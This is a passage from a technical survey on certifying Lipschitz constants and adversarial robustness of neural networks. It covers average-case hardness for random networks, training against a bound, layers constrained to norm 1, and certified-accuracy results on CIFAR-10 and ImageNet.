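Σ σ(u_i(w_i·x)) ≈ (√2/π)√N ≈ 0.45√N.

This is 45 for the network above, and it grows with the width while the true constant does not. On wide random networks, every method that uses only the weights therefore overestimates the constant by a factor that grows like √(N/d). This conclusion does not appear in any of the papers, but it follows from their theorems and the definition of the formal constant. A method that also uses the biases might do better, although there appears to be no polynomial-time method that certifies a bound of order √d for these networks.

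In narrower networks, random weights can make certification easier. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, study random convolutional networks with a fixed number of layers whose width does not grow much from one layer to the next. They prove that all singular values of a layer probably lie between two positive constants, and that the gradient at a given input probably has at least some constant length. The product of the layers' norms is therefore typically within a constant factor of the true Lipschitz constant. The theorem covers smooth activation functions but not the ReLU, though they conjecture that similar ideas would work for it. The networks are fragile, since a single gradient step of bounded length changes the decision with probability at least 0.95.

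### Knowing the typical value is not certifying it

Geuchen and colleagues proved that almost all random networks with one hidden layer have a Lipschitz constant below C√d. This does not certify the bound for a particular network that is said to be random, because its weights may be one of the exceptions or someone may have altered them. A certification algorithm has to return a valid upper bound for every network, however untypical. We can then ask how low its bounds are on typical networks.

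Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein (2019) study this distinction for a random quadratic form in *Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained PCA Problems*. They take a symmetric n × n matrix W whose entries above the diagonal are independent normal variables with variance 1/n, and ask for the maximum of xᵀWx over all vectors x with entries ±1/√n. For large n, this maximum is about 1.526, while the largest eigenvalue of W, which is always an upper bound, is close to 2.

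Assuming a widely believed conjecture from statistical physics, an algorithm by Andrea Montanari finds an x whose value is as close to 1.526 as desired in polynomial time. Proving that no x does much better appears to be hard. Bandeira and colleagues give evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can certify a bound that is below 2 by a fixed amount, such as 1.99.

1. The vectors for which xᵀWx is close to 2 lie near the space spanned by the top few per cent of the eigenvectors. In a random matrix, this space points in a random direction and contains nothing close to a vector of the form ±1/√n.
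2. Keep the eigenvalues of W but rotate its eigenvectors, so that a hidden vector of this form lies almost inside the top space. The maximum of the altered matrix is then close to 2.
3. An algorithm that certifies 1.99 on typical random matrices must return nearly 2 on the altered ones, because its bounds are always valid. It can therefore tell the two kinds of matrix apart.
4. No polynomial of low degree in the data can tell them apart.

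The last step provides evidence rather than a proof. Many fast algorithms amount to evaluating polynomials of degree about log n, and researchers conjecture that if such polynomials fail on a problem of this kind, every polynomial-time algorithm fails. Bandeira and colleagues calculated that polynomials of far higher degree also fail, which suggests that certification takes nearly exponential time.

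Similar gaps occur in other certification problems. *Spectral Planting and the Hardness of Refuting Cuts, Colorability, and Communities* (2020) extends the argument to cuts into more than two groups. *Average-case Hardness of RIP Certification* (2016) concerns matrices that nearly preserve the length of every sparse vector. A random matrix of moderate size almost certainly has this property, but a practitioner may be unable to certify that a particular matrix has it.

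Nobody appears to have published such a result for neural networks. The argument does carry over to one simple family, however. Let

f(x) = |v_1·x| + … + |v_n·x|,

where the v_i are independent standard normal vectors in d dimensions and d grows in proportion to n. For this convex network, the squared ℓ2 constant is the largest value of ‖Vt‖² over vectors t of signs, where V has the columns v_i. It is therefore the maximum of the quadratic form with matrix VᵀV. The entries of VᵀV are not independent, so the theorem does not apply as stated. But the reduction only needs the eigenvectors to point in random directions regardless of the eigenvalues, and those of VᵀV do.

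Under the same conjecture, therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on the spectral bound √n‖V‖ by a fixed percentage for typical networks of this family. When d = n, the bound is about 2n, but the typical Lipschitz constant is at most about 1.80n by Chevet's inequality, a standard result on Gaussian matrices. The bound is then at least 11 per cent too high. As d/n becomes small, the excess approaches 25 per cent, which corresponds to the factor √(π/2) that also limits polynomial-time algorithms in the worst case.

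Random weights therefore leave the problem hard for this family, but not severely so, because semidefinite bounds on these convex networks are never more than 25 per cent too high. For wide random networks with output weights of both signs, the gap between √d and √N is much larger, and no one yet knows whether a fast algorithm can close it.

### Training against a bound

Trained weights follow no known distribution, so average-case analysis does not apply to them. Dirksen and colleagues leave trained ReLU networks to future work. Ordinary training tends to make certification harder. In the LipMIP experiments, both the true Lipschitz constant and the errors of the bounds rose during training. But a developer can include the bound in the training objective, and gradient descent then moves the weights toward a lower bound.

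*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) introduced a method of this kind, called GloRo. As Brau and colleagues describe it, the network gets an additional class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε, where L is the product of norms and ε is the radius to certify. The correct class beats the additional one only if its lead is large enough for a certificate at radius ε. Training can widen the lead or lower L. It can sometimes lower L without changing the function, for example by rescaling badly scaled neurons.

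After training, a search for steep points gave lower bounds on the global ℓ2 constants, which show how tight the product had become.

| Dataset | Lower bound | Product of norms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11.0 | 15.8 | 1.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 5.9 | 12.5 | 2.1 |

On MNIST, the bound is at most about 21 per cent above the true constant. On an ordinarily trained MNIST network with seven hidden layers, the product for ℓ∞ changes was about 73,000 times the largest sampled gradient norm. The figures are not strictly comparable because the architectures and norms differ, but the gap is far too large for those differences to explain. The GloRo networks use the pair-sorting MinMax activation because it worked better than the ReLU.

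A smaller upper bound alone is weaker evidence that the function is flatter. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports a certified constant of 9.8 on MNIST with 97.1 per cent accuracy, against 140.6 and 96.5 per cent for an ordinarily trained network. This improves certification without reducing accuracy, but the certified value may have fallen because the function became flatter, because the bound became tighter, or both. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which introduced LipSDP, also reports smaller upper bounds for robust training methods than for standard training, with the same ambiguity.

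A theorem in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) helps explain why bounds tighten. It applies to deep networks without activation functions, where interval propagation is loose only because it ignores cancellation. Suppose an input reaches the output along two paths with weights 3 and −1. The true slope is 2, but interval propagation adds the absolute values and gets 4. The theorem measures tightness as the ratio of the true slope to this bound, which here is 1/2. With weights 2 and 0, the function is the same but the ratio is 1. According to the theorem, under conditions on how the weights enter the two quantities, a small training step that reduces the extra loss caused by the intervals does not lower this ratio. Real networks have activation functions, so the theorem suggests a mechanism for them but does not establish it.

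The local Lipschitz constant around an image can be much smaller than the global bound, so *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021) uses local bounds during training. However, *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) cites a proof that global constants can certify as much as local ones when the learner controls the model. The learner can in principle replace a network that has steep regions far from the data with one that doesn't.

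None of this conflicts with the hardness proofs, because training against a bound steers the network away from weights for which the bound is loose. The objection about contrived weights is therefore most convincing for networks trained to be certifiable, and it does not help a certifier who receives a finished network from someone else.

### Layers of norm at most 1

A designer can also fix the bound before training begins. If every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1, the product of these norms bounds the network's ℓ2 Lipschitz constant by 1. An image's certified radius is then its margin divided by √2, which can be computed in one forward pass.

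Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways of keeping the norms at or below 1. The first is a penalty in the training objective, which can push each matrix W towards being orthogonal, meaning that WᵀW is the identity and W preserves all lengths, but the result is only approximate. The second is a parameterisation, which computes W from an unconstrained matrix θ by a formula that always gives a norm of at most 1, such as W = exp(θ − θᵀ), which is orthogonal for every θ. In the 2 × 2 case, θ − θᵀ contains a single free number φ, and W is the rotation by the angle φ, so gradient descent can change φ to any value without breaking the constraint. The third starts from orthogonal matrices and keeps the optimiser within the set of such matrices.

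This avoids the hard problem of computing the exact constant, but the resulting bound can be loose, as the triangle network shows. Both of its layers have norm √3. Dividing their weights by √3 gives both layers norm 1, so the network's constant is at most 1. The true constant is √2/3, about 0.47, which would allow a certified radius more than twice as large.

The same rescaling turns any ReLU network into one with layers of norm at most 1. It divides the weights of each layer i by a number c_i that is at least the layer's norm, and the biases by c_1c_2⋯c_i. This divides the whole function, and hence its Lipschitz constant, by the known product of all the c_i. A fast algorithm for computing the Lipschitz constant of norm-1 networks would therefore work for all ReLU networks. Every hardness result for general ℓ2 constants still holds for norm-1 networks, including the hardness of deciding whether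 the constant is zero. The bound of 1 is useful because the designer doesn't need the true constant if training produces margins that are large compared with 1. Larger margins require a steeper function, so training also tends to bring the true constant closer to 1.

With ReLUs, some slack is unavoidable even for simple functions such as |x|. If a network has one input and one hidden layer, and its input weights w_i and output weights u_i form vectors of length at most 1, then the sum of all |u_i w_i| is at most 1. Only neurons with positive w_i are active for large positive x, and only those with negative w_i for large negative x. The absolute slopes on the two sides therefore sum to at most 1, and the best symmetric result is |x|/2. A layer that also adds its unchanged input to its output can do better, since x − 2σ(x) equals −|x| and still has Lipschitz constant 1. Brau and colleagues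 cite a 2025 proof that such residual ReLU networks can approximate every scalar function with Lipschitz constant 1 on a bounded, closed set of inputs.

The true Lipschitz constant is easy to compute when all hidden layers are as wide as the input, all weight matrices are orthogonal, and the activation function is the absolute value. The absolute value has slopes 1 and −1, so the activation layers preserve lengths, as the orthogonal matrices do. The gradient therefore has the same length as the vector of output weights under every activation pattern, and this length is the Lipschitz constant. The certified radius can still be smaller than the distance to the nearest change of decision, because the gradient may change direction as the input moves.

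Attention layers, the central component of transformers, do not fit this scheme. They multiply the input by weights that depend on the input itself, so their slope is unbounded over all inputs. Modified versions have finite Lipschitz constants, but according to Brau and colleagues, no transformer has been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Certified accuracy and its price

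The standard measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The smallest radius commonly used is 36/255 in ℓ2, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. A change of this length could alter a single colour value by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values by about two thirds of a step each.

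Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report the results below, in per cent, in *LipNeXt*. The LipNeXt network combines orthogonal matrices, image shifts and absolute values, and its optimiser moves along the set of orthogonal matrices. AOL (2022) and BRONet (2025) are earlier networks. Some networks were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

| Network | Artificial images | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
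|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

AOL has the lowest ordinary accuracy but certifies the most images at the largest radius among the networks trained without artificial data, so the ranking depends on the measure used. More training data helps in every case. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement in which doubling the training set raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 5 per cent.

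Ideally, we would measure the effect of certifiable training on accuracy by comparing networks that differ in nothing else. The GloRo experiments come close, because they used the same basic architecture with and without certifiable training. Ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.7 to 77.0 per cent with certifiable training, and certified accuracy at 36/255 was 58.4 per cent. LipNeXt reaches 92.7 per cent ordinary accuracy with 512 million parameters and artificial data, but the best unconstrained classifiers get well over 95 per cent.

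An image without a certificate may still be robust. Under a standard attack, the GloRo network still classified 69.2 per cent of the images correctly, so its true robust accuracy lies between 58.4 per cent, the certified share, and 69.2 per cent. Up to 10.8 per cent of the images may therefore be robust but uncertified.

Certificates can also overstate robustness if the software does not carry out the mathematics exactly. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and co-authors found exploitable errors in GloRo's reference implementation. In one demonstration, the implementation certified 98.42 per cent of the MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that radius. LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers and approximates the matrix exponential, then restores orthogonality at the end of each pass through the data. Its bound of 1 is therefore exact only up to rounding errors,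 which a strict certificate would have to account for.

The loss of accuracy is greater on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. With two billion parameters, LipNeXt reaches 57.0 per cent ordinary accuracy and certifies 41.2 per cent of the images at 36/255. When Hu and colleagues trained the same architecture for a radius of 1, ordinary accuracy fell to 41.0 per cent, and the network certified 22.4 per cent of the images at that radius.
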